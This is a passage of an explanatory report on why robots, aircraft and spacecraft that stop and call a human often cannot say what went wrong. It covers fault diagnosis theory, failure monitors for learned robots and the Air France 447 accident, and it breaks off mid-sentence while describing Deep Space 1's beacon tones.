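# Why autonomous systems that stop and ask for help often cannot say what went wrong

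## What happens when an autonomous system stops and calls a human

Engineers design robots, driverless cars, aircraft autopilots, spacecraft and AI agents to call a human when they cannot continue alone. Often the call signals little more than that something is wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner may stop in the middle of a kitchen with a red light on. Its owner finds a level floor, no obstacles and nothing wound round the brush, and cannot tell why the machine stopped or how to restart it.

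Robot vacuums now on sale can stop and signal an error without showing which one it is. Samsung's *What do the LED lights on my Bespoke Jet Bot Combo mean?* defines a red light that blinks while the machine stands still as "There is an error with the device". A solid red ring on iRobot's Roomba means much the same, and owners press a button or open a phone app to identify the error. More complex robots are also coming into homes. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, described a humanoid from the company 1X that unloads dishwashers and waters plants but still needs help. Stops are common. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of 52 studies, reported that robots in the field often averaged no more than a few hours between failures, though that figure is older than today's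 machines.

### From the fault to the restart

Suppose flour has settled over one of the downward-facing sensors that keep the robot from driving off a staircase. The flour is the *fault*, the underlying cause. It does no harm until the robot moves and the sensor gets no reading from the floor, so the software records a drop where there is none. The robot backs away, turns, and records another drop. The kitchen stays half cleaned. The *failure* is this visible result, that the machine has not done its job.

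*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defined this chain precisely in 2004. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as the false record of a drop. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to infer it. A fault can lie dormant, and many errors never show outside the system, so a person who sees a failure has to reason backwards through states they can't see. In a laboratory example from *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*, an overexposed camera image (fault) keeps the robot from detecting a white glue bottle (error), and the bottle is then missing from what the robot presents to its human partner (failure). The partner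 sees only that the robot has left out a bottle that is in plain view.

The meanings of these words vary between standards and fields, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out. That paper follows an international standard in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, so the error comes first. *Helping or watching it happen*, a study of people playing a game with a failing robot, uses "error" and "failure" interchangeably because the source of a breakdown is often unclear. A reader of incident reports therefore has to check whether "fault" means the cause or the symptom. In this report it means the cause, as in NASA's draft handbook on spacecraft fault management (2012), which defines a fault as a physical or logical cause that explains a failure.

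Back in the kitchen, a monitor, which is a routine that compares what the machine is doing with what it should be doing, detects a problem. This one might count attempts to drive off and trip at the tenth. It has then established only that the robot cannot get going. That is enough for its purpose, which *Finding faults* (2021), a survey of diagnostics for industrial machinery, describes as triggering a response. The survey calls the time between when a fault occurs and when it is recognized "fault latency". In the kitchen, this might be a minute of shuffling back and forth, or a week if the robot sat in its dock with flour on the sensor.

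The robot then cuts power to its wheels and brush. NASA calls the equivalent step on a spacecraft *safing*, in which the craft gives up its current mission goal for a reduced set of goals that preserve the craft itself. The handbook requires safing to work in every identifiable situation, such as loss of power or loss of attitude (the craft's orientation), whatever the cause, even when engineers cannot think of a fault that would produce the situation. This is sound design, since waiting for a diagnosis could make safing come too late. The craft can therefore protect itself without knowing the cause, but the handbook acknowledges that the operations team must be able to diagnose each of these cases and recover from it.

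Some systems cannot stop safely. NASA lists launch, orbit insertion and docking among the events during which a spacecraft usually has to keep operating through a failure. An airliner in cruise cannot halt either, so its autopilot disconnects and leaves the flying to the pilots. *Escalation* is when a system stops, or stops deciding alone, and calls a human. The *overseer* is the human who receives the call and can act on it, who may be a pilot, a remote assistant, an engineer, a passer-by or the owner of a vacuum cleaner. The *failure report* is whatever the system transmits about the failure, in words, codes, lights or motion, such as the one red light in the kitchen.

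The overseer has to do the rest of the work. Honig and Oron-Gilad divided this work into stages, adapting a model of how people process warnings. A person notices the signal, understands it, fits it to what they already believe about the machine, finds the motivation to deal with it, decides on a remedy and carries it out. A problem at any stage can hold up the later ones. The owner in the kitchen noticed the signal at once and is willing to help, but doesn't understand it, and a brighter light or a louder beep would not change that.

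So the owner tries whatever is easy, such as switching the robot off and on or carrying it into the hall. The robot may well start, run for a minute and stop again, because the flour is still on the sensor. A restart is therefore weak evidence that the remedy was the right one. NASA distinguishes a failure *response*, which retains or regains control over the state of the system, from a failure *recovery*, which restores the functions the system needs for its goals. Stopping the wheels was a response, but recovery requires somebody to wipe the sensor before the robot can resume for good.

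### Detecting a fault and diagnosing it

*Detection* means establishing that some fault is present, and *diagnosis* means establishing which one. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017), the manual for a software package used in designing fault monitors, puts the difference in mathematical terms. Write the faults under consideration as a vector $f = (f_1, \dots, f_n)$, where $f_j = 0$ if the $j$-th fault is absent. Detection is a single yes-or-no decision:

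$$f = 0 \quad \text{or} \quad f \neq 0.$$

Engineers call the diagnostic step isolation. It requires deciding whether each component, from $f_1$ to $f_n$, is zero. With ten possible faults, detection has two possible answers, while isolation has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ if any combination of faults can occur together. This difference helps explain why the manual calls isolation significantly more difficult. A fault that nobody put on the list has no component to test, so even a perfect isolation routine would never identify it.

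NASA further divides diagnosis into isolation, which finds the possible locations of a cause, and identification, which finds the possible causes. The handbook adds that isolation goes only "to a defined level of granularity", and the choice of level matters a great deal to an overseer. In the kitchen, "navigation system" would be true but nearly useless. "Front left sensor" would be incomplete but sufficient, because anyone who turned the robot over and looked at that sensor would see the flour.

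iRobot's *Charging Error Chart* describes a commercial robot that gives a partial diagnosis. Charging depends on the battery, the robot and the dock. When the robot detects a fault in any of them, it stops charging for safety, turns its ring red and plays a voice message. The accompanying code narrows the search to one part of the system, but the owner still has to find out what is wrong with that part.

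Without help diagnosing the fault, an overseer has only the symptoms. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite research in which the link between symptom and cause was often unclear even to trained roboticists, so an overseer's confusion doesn't mean they weren't paying attention.

### The four questions an overseer has to answer

To get a stopped machine working again, the overseer needs to know four things. In the kitchen, good answers would run roughly like this:

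1. What failed? The robot cannot drive. Its brush and battery are fine.
2. Why? A front sensor gets no reading from the floor, most likely because something covers it.
3. What state are things in now? Half the floor is clean, the motors are off, and it is safe to pick the robot up.
4. What should the overseer do? Wipe the sensor, put the robot down and press the button.

*Human, we have a problem*, by Pomarlan, Cangalovic and colleagues, proposes a similar list for software that describes a robot's failures in words. The software should tell the human that the robot has registered a failure, what kind of failure it was, why it happened, whether the robot has a plan and, if not, what the human should do and why. They had not yet tested the proposal on people, but their reasoning about causes explains why an overseer can rarely skip the second question. After some failures, a person only has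 to repair the consequences, for example by picking up an item the robot dropped. In other cases the cause persists and somebody has to remove it first, as when an appliance will not turn on until someone plugs it in. Flour on a sensor is a persisting cause, so carrying the robot into the hall does not help.

The question about the present state is easy to overlook because an overseer standing beside a small robot can answer much of it by looking, but it is harder to answer from a distance. Honig and Oron-Gilad describe an analysis of critical incidents at an urban search-and-rescue competition, where a robot or its operator ran into a problem. All of these incidents came from a gap in awareness, for instance of where the robot was, what it was doing or what surrounded it.

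The red light leaves all four questions unanswered. It would look the same for a jammed wheel, a crashed program or a damaged battery, though each needs a completely different remedy and the owner might do best not to touch a damaged battery at all. The light is a *generic signal*, an escalation that conveys that there is trouble, and perhaps how urgent it is, but not what the trouble is. In one experiment that Honig and Oron-Gilad review, a robot used sound to call for help and light to show how urgent the request was. A bystander could judge from this how fast to come, but not what to do on arrival.

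A generic signal still has some value because it shows that the machine has detected the failure. Pomarlan and colleagues put detection first on their list with good reason, since a robot can drop what it is carrying and drive on to its destination without any of its software detecting the loss. An owner who sees a red signal at least knows that the robot has not simply finished. Some overseers need nothing more, such as a robotaxi company's remote assistant who can look through the car's cameras.

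A light can also identify a specific fault. On the Roomba, iRobot uses a red sweep toward the rear to mean that the dust bin is full, so an owner who has learned the pattern knows what is wrong and what to do about it. Honig and Oron-Gilad judge that lights and icons can represent a small number of distinct states, while simple tones cannot explain a cause. The solid red ring doesn't identify the fault because dozens of faults can share it.

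A spoken message can include more detail. In *Help, Anyone?* (Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, 2016), a home robot announced, "I'm stuck. Please push me away from the obstacle." The message gives both a cause and a remedy. But it was easy to write because the cause was already known. The failures were staged and an experimenter in the next room was steering the robot, so no software had to diagnose the problem before the message played.

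The user study *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) assumes that everyday users must understand why a robot failed before they can help it. In another, *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), participants were confused when a robot shook its head without speaking.

### Failure legibility and legible motion

The *failure legibility* of a system is how well an overseer can tell, in the time available, what went wrong and what to do. It depends on the overseer and the time available as much as on the system. An error code that an engineer understands at a glance means nothing to the robot's owner, and a ten-page log that would satisfy an investigator next week is no use to a pilot with thirty seconds. This dependence also distinguishes failure legibility from *transparency*, the general availability of information about how a system works and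 what it is doing. A manufacturer could publish all of the vacuum cleaner's code without helping the owner understand what went wrong.

Robotics already has an older use of the word "legible". Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, borrowed it from handwriting and defined legible motion as motion that lets an observer quickly and confidently infer the robot's goal. Their standard case is a robot hand reaching for one of two objects that stand close together. A direct reach is efficient, but for much of the way it could be heading for either. If the hand swings wide of the red object, the observer can tell early that it is going for the green one. They model the observer as weighing each possible goal $G$ against the part of the path $\xi$ seen so far:

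$$P(G \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid G)\,P(G).$$

The sooner the correct goal ranks above the others, the more legible the motion. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) still uses the term this way, for robots that pass people in hallways.

Failure legibility concerns a different inference, in which an observer sees a stopped or misbehaving machine and works out the cause and the remedy. The model for motion does not apply here. To compute $P(\xi \mid G)$, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently toward its goal, which makes inefficient detours improbable. A robot that shuffles back and forth on a flat kitchen floor is not moving efficiently toward anything, and once it has halted, there is no more motion to interpret. The owner may know that the robot's goal was to clean the floor, but this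 does not help them identify the flour as the cause.

An overseer may not get a usable answer for three reasons. First, the cause may be unknown, because a monitor tripped and nothing in the machine then worked out why. Second, the machine may have recorded the cause without passing it on, as when the front sensor is recorded as the cause in an internal log but the casing shows only a red light. Third, the machine may give a wrong account, so that the owner takes apart a wheel that was never jammed. The order matters because a system cannot pass on a cause it has not established, and it has to give an account before anyone can check whether that account is true.

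## Detecting that something is wrong without knowing what

A monitor often reduces everything it observes to one quantity and trips when that quantity passes a limit. Many different faults can push it past the limit, so the monitor can trip without establishing which one occurred.

The watchdog timer is a simple case. A program has to reset a counter at regular intervals, and if the counter runs out, a separate circuit halts or restarts the machine. An endless loop, an overloaded processor or a program waiting for an unplugged sensor will all let the counter run out. The timer also catches faults its designers never thought of, because it responds to any missed reset, whatever the cause. But for the same reason, a timeout is little help in identifying the cause.

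### One score and one limit

Developers of learned robots use the same arrangement with a more elaborate quantity. Many of these robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines a monitor for such a robot as a function $s$. It takes the whole history of observations and actions up to time $t$, written $\tau_t$, and returns a single number for how much that history differs from a successful run. The monitor fires the first time this number exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

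$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}.$$

The paper's design objective is a monitor that reliably separates successes from failures and fires early. Identifying the cause of a failure is not part of that objective, so a monitor could meet it perfectly without distinguishing a dropped cup from a blocked arm.

*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that uses the internal activations of a vision-language-action model to output one number, the likelihood that the task will fail. Its developers trained it on successful and failed runs and tested it on tasks it hadn't been trained on. They found that the activations carry much the same information about success and failure across tasks. This helps the detector work on new tasks, but it probably also limits what the detector could report, since a feature that all failures share can't distinguish between them.

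SAFE uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that can set an alarm threshold from the scores of past runs. A developer who will accept false alarms in 5% of successful runs can set the threshold for that rate, which should hold as long as new runs resemble the old ones. The guarantee covers only how often false alarms occur, so it doesn't help a developer identify what went wrong when an alarm is raised.

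Other detectors measure uncertainty in the robot's *policy*, the part of the software that chooses its next movement. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cites several, including one by Lee and Har that derives its estimate from perturbations. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when a robot meets an object unlike any in its training data. An unfamiliar cup, poor light or a smeared lens could all raise it, so a high reading may itself need explaining. The paper also cites methods for explaining uncertainty estimates.

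### The fault signature matrix

To identify a fault they have detected, engineers run several checks that respond to different faults and compare the results with the pattern each fault would produce. *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis*, by Cordier, Dague and colleagues, explains the method with a small circuit. Three multipliers, M1 to M3, compute $ac$, $bd$ and $ce$. Adder A1 adds the first two products to give the output $f$, and adder A2 adds the last two to give $g$. With inputs $a=2$, $b=2$, $c=3$, $d=3$ and $e=2$, every product should be 6 and both outputs should be 12, but the sensors show $f=10$ and $g=12$.

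The engineers then compute *residuals*, which are differences between what the sensors measure and what a healthy system would produce:

$$\begin{aligned} r_1 &= f - (ac + bd) = -2\\ r_2 &= g - (bd + ce) = 0\\ r_3 &= (f - g) - (ac - ce) = -2 \end{aligned}$$

One nonzero residual is enough for detection. For diagnosis, they write 1 for each residual that differs from zero and 0 for each that doesn't, which gives the pattern $(1, 0, 1)$. They compare it with the *fault signature matrix*, in which each column is the signature of one faulty component:

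| Check | A1 | A2 | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $r_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $r_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The pattern fits a fault in either A1 or M1. Further arithmetic on these measurements cannot show which one lost the 2, because no sensor reads the value passed between them.

The matrix gives exact conditions for both steps. The checks can detect a fault if its column contains at least one 1. They can tell two faults apart if the columns differ in at least one row. Kościelny, Syfert and colleagues (2016), in *Fault Isolability with Different Forms of the Faults–Symptoms Relation*, write the second condition as

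$$f_k \text{ and } f_m \text{ are isolable} \iff v_{j,k} \neq v_{j,m} \text{ for some check } j,$$

where $v_{j,k}$ is the entry for check $j$ and fault $k$. With $J$ yes-or-no checks, engineers can distinguish at most $2^J - 1$ faults, since the pattern of all zeros belongs to the healthy system.

In practice, checks usually distinguish fewer faults than they could in theory. Kościelny and colleagues give an example with two connected water tanks, three checks and seven faults. Three checks could be enough to distinguish all seven faults, but here they separate them into only four groups. A leak in the first tank has the same signature as a faulty flow meter at its inlet, and a leak in the second tank has the same signature as a clog in its outlet.

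A leak and a clog look alike because the software reduces each residual to "zero" or "not zero", which drops its sign. The two faults have opposite signs in the equations for the tanks, since a leak lets out too much water and a clog too little. A check with three values ($-1$, $0$ and $+1$) would keep the sign. The order in which checks fail can also help, and in this example it separates two faulty level gauges that otherwise look the same. A monitor that records only that a limit was crossed may therefore discard information that could have narrowed down the cause.

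Software tests can also show that a program is wrong without showing where. In *Bridging Hardware and Software Diagnosis*, Travé-Massuyès and Wotawa (2024) describe a short program that calculates the area and perimeter of circles and squares. They put a mistake in one line and ran six tests, one of which failed. They then scored each line for suspicion by counting how often it had run in passing and failing tests. Three lines tied for the highest score, 0.707, because all three had run in exactly the same tests, so the scores could not show which of them contained the mistake.

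A passing check also doesn't prove that the components involved are working. Matching columns exactly, as above, assumes that a broken component causes every check it takes part in to fail. Cordier and colleagues point out that this assumption is not logically sound, because two faults can cancel each other out. In their circuit, M2 might produce 4 instead of 6, which would lower both outputs to 10, while A2 adds 2 too many and brings $g$ back to 12. Without the assumption, the same readings have two further explanations, each with a pair of faulty components.

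### A robot that fails to fetch an object

Suppose a robot has to fetch an object from a shelf, and its software runs three checks: whether the camera sees the object, whether the grip force is normal, and whether the robot finishes by its deadline. There are four possible faults, all equally likely. In the matrix, 1 means that the check fails:

| Check | Object hidden | Object absent | Gripper worn | Path blocked |
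|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object seen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grip force normal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deadline met | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The deadline check detects every fault but doesn't help identify which one occurred. We can measure this in *bits*, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Four equally likely faults represent $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of uncertainty, and a missed deadline leaves both bits because any of the four faults would have caused it. An overseer who guessed the fault would be right one time in four.

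With all three checks, a worn gripper and a blocked path each have a signature of their own. The other half of the time the pattern is $(1, 0, 1)$, which leaves one bit of uncertainty between a hidden object and an absent one. The average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 0 = 0.5 \text{ bit},$$

and the overseer's best guess is now right three times in four. Most of the improvement comes from the camera. The deadline and camera checks together leave 1 bit, while the deadline and grip checks leave about 1.19.

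These figures assume that exactly one fault is present and that the checks never err. If the shelf is nearly always stocked, "hidden" is much more likely than "absent". The remaining half bit of uncertainty matters to the overseer, who has to move a box if the item is hidden and find a replacement if it is absent. Repeating the three checks from the same position won't help, because they will give the same pattern. The robot could distinguish the two cases by moving its camera to look behind the box.

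### How stopping affects the evidence

A robot that freezes as soon as it misses the deadline never moves its camera. There is a formal theory of how much this matters. In *discrete-event systems*, a machine passes from state to state through a sequence of events, only some of which, such as commands and sensor readings, appear in its record. In *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (1998), Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis build on a definition of diagnosability that they published with colleagues in 1995. Roughly, a system is diagnosable if, within a limited number of events after any failure, only a system with that type of failure could have produced its record.

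To put this precisely, let $s$ be a sequence of events that ends in a failure of type $i$, let $t$ be any continuation of it, and let $P$ be the operation that erases the unobservable events. There must be a number $n_i$, which doesn't depend on $s$ or $t$, such that

$$|t| \geq n_i \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every sequence } w \text{ with } P(w) = P(st) \text{ contains a failure of type } i.$$

A *diagnoser* is a program used to check diagnosability. It tracks every state the machine could be in, given the record so far, and labels each with the failures that would have led there. If every possible state carries the same failure label, that failure has occurred. If only some do, the diagnosis is uncertain. It can stay uncertain forever if the machine can keep repeating a loop in which healthy and failed versions generate the same record. A machine that never halts is diagnosable if and only if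 it has no such loops.

A machine can also remain uncertain because it halted. Sampath and colleagues give a small example. A machine performs an observable event $a$. Then either a hidden failure occurs, followed by the observable event $d$, or a harmless hidden event occurs, followed by the observable event $c$. If the machine keeps running, $d$ or $c$ reveals what happened. If it halts just before that event, the record contains only $a$ in both cases. Similarly, a robot might close its gripper and halt before taking the weight reading that would have shown whether it was holding anything.

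A halt alone can also show that a machine has failed, if a working machine would have kept going at that point.

A designer can therefore make a machine easier or harder to diagnose without changing its sensors. According to the paper, two controllers can both achieve all the design goals for the same system, yet only one may allow its failures to be diagnosed. The paper's procedure starts from the behavior that the designers consider acceptable and removes the courses of action that would let the machine halt while the diagnosis is still uncertain, keeping as much of the remaining behavior as possible. This requires a complete model of the machine, including its failures, and the effort of building the diagnoser can grow exponentially with the size of that model. The procedure is therefore easier to apply to a pump and a valve, the paper's example, than to a household robot.

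### Whether a faulty machine should run another test

The case for freezing is that further action by a faulty machine can make things worse. Spacecraft designers give safing priority over diagnosis for this reason. But some tests are much riskier than others, and the fetching robot allows a rough calculation. After the pattern $(1, 0, 1)$, the overseer's best guess is right half the time. Let $W$ be the cost of trying the wrong remedy, $H$ the cost of an accident and $p$ the probability that moving the camera causes one. If the move would settle the question and otherwise costs nothing, it is worth making when

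$$pH < \tfrac{1}{2}W.$$

A stationary robot tilting its camera easily meets this condition, but one swinging an arm that holds a pan of boiling water doesn't, because the possible harm far exceeds the inconvenience of a wasted trip to the kitchen.

The risk $p$ of a test movement is hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate it for a machine in working order, but this machine has an unknown fault, which could be in the joint that the test would use. A cautious designer would start with tests that involve no movement, such as analyzing readings already in memory, and then move on to tests that only move a sensor. Tests that push, grip or carry something would need much stronger justification.

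Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, combine a detector that estimates a robot's current risk of failure with a predictor that estimates the risk from the action it is about to take. They developed the system to warn of failures before they happen, and tested it in simulation and on real robots. The same kind of prediction could in principle be used to rank diagnostic tests by risk. However, the system learns from recorded successes and failures, so it may underestimate the danger when the fault is unlike any in the recordings.

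### Inferring the cause from past failures

An autonomous system can diagnose a failure without further tests by comparing it with earlier ones. In *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, Thierauf, Law and colleagues (2024) built this method into a robot that collects parts for an assembly task. They wrapped a small piece of plastic round one finger of its gripper so that the gripper could not close, and gave the robot no information about the change.

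The robot's software records how often each action succeeds, along with the actions that came before it. It groups these records into *contexts*, such as normal operation or a period when the gripper was jammed. Closing the gripper almost always works in normal operation. If it fails, the software looks for the context that makes the recent run of successes and failures most probable, and may infer a jam. It can then use what it recorded during earlier jams to predict how other actions will turn out, including ones the robot has not tried since the failure. The probability that a whole plan succeeds is the product of the probabilities for its steps:

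$$P(\pi) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \text{success}(a_i).$$

If the gripper is jammed, any plan that depends on it scores close to zero, so the robot can reject an instruction or propose another plan before it acts. The paper acknowledges that the formula treats the steps as independent, which isn't always true.

When a failure fits no recorded context, the software creates a new one. Thierauf and colleagues explain that the robot can then conclude that something in the world has changed but might not be able to determine what. Later failures that match can go in the same context, but that context needs a label before the robot can describe the cause to a human.

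A robot can also fail before it moves, when its planning software finds no way to achieve the goal. *Plan Failure Analysis* (Baral, Son and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that a human has asked to build a second stack of two blue blocks. The robot doesn't have enough blue blocks of its own, so no plan exists, and the software returns another generic signal, "no plan found".

The method looks for additions that would make the task possible. It represents a planning problem as $\langle F, A, I, G \rangle$, where $F$ contains the facts that can change, $A$ the available actions, $I$ the initial situation and $G$ the goal. Designers supply a list of extra facts and actions, and the software searches for a subset that yields a working plan. In the example, adding one action, asking permission to use one of the human's blocks, is enough. The method ranks answers with fewer added actions higher,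 so this one ranks above asking for two blocks. It also excludes answers that simply assume different facts, such as one of the robot's other blocks being blue. Any added fact has to change during the plan, so a blue block would count only if the robot could buy paint and paint it.

Detecting that something is wrong is usually easy, but planning is an exception. Proving that no plan exists is as hard as planning itself, and in the general case no algorithm can always do it. A real planner may run out of time, and the timeout would not show whether the task is impossible or the search was too short.

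### Faults that nobody listed

Each of these methods relies on a list of signatures, contexts or possible additions. If the true fault isn't on the list, the software must either report "unknown" or name the wrong cause.

Suppose the fetching robot's camera cable comes loose. The camera doesn't see the object, the grip force is normal and the robot misses its deadline, so the pattern is $(1, 0, 1)$. This matches both "hidden" and "absent", so the software doesn't report "unknown". If the robot then moves its camera to tell them apart, it still sees nothing and reports "absent", so the extra test makes the wrong diagnosis look more certain.

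"Unknown" is the natural answer only when the pattern matches no column. The four listed faults use three of the seven possible failure patterns, and any of the other four would show that something is missing from the list. One of these, $(1, 1, 1)$, could mean an unlisted fault or two listed ones at once, such as a hidden object and a worn gripper. Cordier and colleagues report that engineers generally look for the closest signature rather than an exact match. This helps when sensors are noisy, but $(1, 1, 1)$ is one entry away from "hidden", "absent" and "worn gripper", so the software would report one of those faults instead of "unknown".

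Anomaly detectors don't need a list of faults. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which developers can build from successful runs and a description of the task. One part checks whether the movements the policy plans from moment to moment are consistent with each other. Another uses a vision-language model to answer questions about the robot's progress from video. Sentinel can detect failures that nobody anticipated because it compares the robot's behavior with success rather than with known kinds of failure. It indicates whether the trouble showed up as erratic planning or as a lack of progress, but either could have many causes.

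Some methods can also narrow down a fault that nobody foresaw. The one Cordier and colleagues describe needs only a model of how each component behaves when it works. If M1 produces the wrong number, the checks identify M1 as faulty whether it has overheated, cracked or failed in a way no engineer imagined. That may be all an overseer needs to know if they can replace the component. But the method can only identify components in the model, so it cannot identify a cause outside the robot, such as a box in front of the object.

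*RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a model that predicts which phase of the task the robot is in and whether the task has failed or finished. The monitor has no list of causes, but knowing the phase helps narrow them down. A failure on the way to the shelf suggests a blocked path, while a failure during the grasp suggests a problem with the gripper.

Software that can't name a fault can still report which checks failed and which passed. A report such as "object not seen, grip force normal, deadline missed" would let an overseer rule out the gripper and start by checking the shelf and the camera. The machine already has this information when it stops.

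## Knowing the cause and not passing it on

A machine can also identify the cause of a problem without reporting it to the human. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its computers had run a check for blocked speed probes, and the check had worked, but the pilots saw only what the computers did as a result.

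### From iced probes to a disconnected autopilot

An airliner measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, and its computers compare their readings. The flight was cruising at night at about 35,000 feet, with the captain resting and two co-pilots at the controls. Shortly after 2:10 UTC the measured speeds dropped, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes.

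Two sets of computers reacted almost at once. The flight guidance computers found that the speeds disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm. The automatic thrust control disconnected too. The flight control computers, which turn the pilots' stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, registered a sudden drop in several speeds together. They rejected the air data and switched to a form of *alternate law*, a fallback mode in which the aircraft no longer prevents a stall. (In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.)

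The cockpit's central message screen, the ECAM, displayed the loss of automatic thrust and the change to alternate law, among other things. French investigators concluded that no failure message clearly indicated that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds. Several systems had identified the origin of the problem, but each generated messages only about how it was affected. The investigators listed the lack of a clear display of the inconsistency among the factors that contributed to the accident.

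The autopilot alarm, rather than the speed readings, first alerted the co-pilots to a problem. About ten seconds later both called out that the speed readings had gone wrong, one saying "we've lost the speeds". Neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, in which pilots set the nose angle and engine thrust to known values instead of following the speed display.

The co-pilot who wasn't flying read the ECAM, as his training had taught him. It displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. He also switched his colleague's display to another source of air data just as the original source was about to recover, which prolonged the wrong reading. The co-pilot who was flying kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and began to stall within about a minute of the autopilot disconnecting. It hit the sea a little over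 four minutes after the disconnection. The bad readings that started all this lasted only 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 on the right.

### What a clearer message could have changed

The co-pilots already knew that the speed readings had failed, so a message repeating this would have added little. But they didn't connect the symptom with the procedure. A message such as "airspeed unreliable, apply the procedure" would have made that connection for them and given the co-pilot reading the ECAM a reason to stop searching. The investigators thought that the succession of messages gave an impression of accumulating failures, when the crew faced a single loss of speed information.

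Following the procedure would have removed another source of confusion, because it has pilots turn off the *flight director*, a pair of bars on the main display that show where to steer. On Flight 447 the bars disappeared and returned several times, and they indicated that the pilots should raise the nose when the aircraft was close to stalling. The investigators thought the co-pilot who was flying had probably tried to follow them.

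But no message could have prevented the first sharp pull on the stick, which came within about four seconds of the autopilot disconnecting. The investigators attributed its force to startle and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. The co-pilots had not trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude either, and their training exercise had shown no ECAM messages, so the crowded screen did not look like what they had practiced. Other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had also failed to carry out the emergency maneuver.

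The stall warning is stronger evidence that clarity isn't enough. A synthetic voice called "Stall, stall", and at one stage the warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break. It was specific and correct, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. Another alarm, for leaving the assigned altitude, had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before this warning began, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the co-pilots failed to register the voice. They may also have disbelieved it, as crews had in earlier incidents. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings for the wing's angle as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled.

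A dedicated airspeed message would therefore have been most likely to help in the half-minute or so after the first pull, when one co-pilot was free to read it and the crew could still recover the aircraft. Once the stall had begun, a message about the probes would have been true but of little use, because the crew needed to know that the nose had to come down.

### How regulators and Airbus responded

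A bulletin on unreliable airspeed from the European aviation regulator (EASA, 2009) recommended, but did not require, that airlines make sure their crews could detect and identify the problem themselves. In 2012 the French investigators asked the agency to study a dedicated warning for when the computers' monitoring is triggered.

They also asked regulators to consider a cockpit gauge for the angle at which the wing meets the air. In its *2013 Annual Safety Recommendations Review*, EASA agreed that this information could help pilots avoid a stall, but objected that a new gauge would require training and slightly increase the workload on every normal flight, when it is of little benefit. EASA preferred to put the information on the speed scale, which pilots already watch. This is a reasonable objection to adding a new instrument for each accident, but it applies less to a message that appears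 only when something has failed.

The Australian transport safety investigator (ATSB, 2019) examined an A320 alert labeled NAV ADR DISAGREE (an ADR is a unit that supplies air data). A disagreement about either airspeed or the wing's angle to the airflow could trigger the alert, and the label didn't indicate which. If the speeds had disagreed only briefly, the crew would find nothing wrong when they checked them and might blame the angle sensors. Airbus replied that it would add a dedicated red warning, NAV ALL SPD UNCERTAIN, which identifies the problem and calls for the procedure. It planned to fit this to new A320s from 2019, ten years after the accident.

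Airspeed alerts still had a gap during take-off. ATSB's *Alerts and guidance for unreliable airspeed indications on take-off* (2025) describes an A330 that took off from Brisbane in 2018 with covers still on all three probes. Red flags replaced the speeds on the pilots' displays early in the take-off run. ATSB (2022) found that the A330 had no sound alert for this failure, although other critical failures had one. In April 2025 Airbus published a modification for the A330-900 that rejects an air data source when its airspeed differs from the ground speed by more than 30 knots. Below 80 knots, the aircraft then sounds a chime and displays a message. Above 80 knots, it deliberately withholds the alert until after take-off because abandoning a take-off at high speed is itself hazardous.

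If several speeds are wrong, the message is NAV ADR DISAGREE, the label the Australian investigators had found ambiguous on the A320. The chime should get the pilots' attention much sooner, but the label still doesn't mention airspeed.

Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2026) offers these take-off alerts to airlines as safety improvements "beyond requirements". It also lists software that disconnects the flight director when the stall warning sounds in alternate law and doesn't turn it back on automatically. This corrects the conflict on Flight 447 between the flight director's bars and the stall warning. The digest leaves out anything already covered by mandatory actions, so an airline could decline these changes.

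### The four tones of Deep Space 1

In the second case, engineers left the cause out of the signal on purpose. NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technologies, including a way for a spacecraft to report its condition with a single radio tone. Controllers would normally download detailed data several times a week, most of which would show that nothing was wrong. According to JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations*, small antennas and cheap receivers can pick up a tone, which frees NASA's few large antennas for other missions.

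Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor*, define the four tones by how soon the ground team has to make contact:
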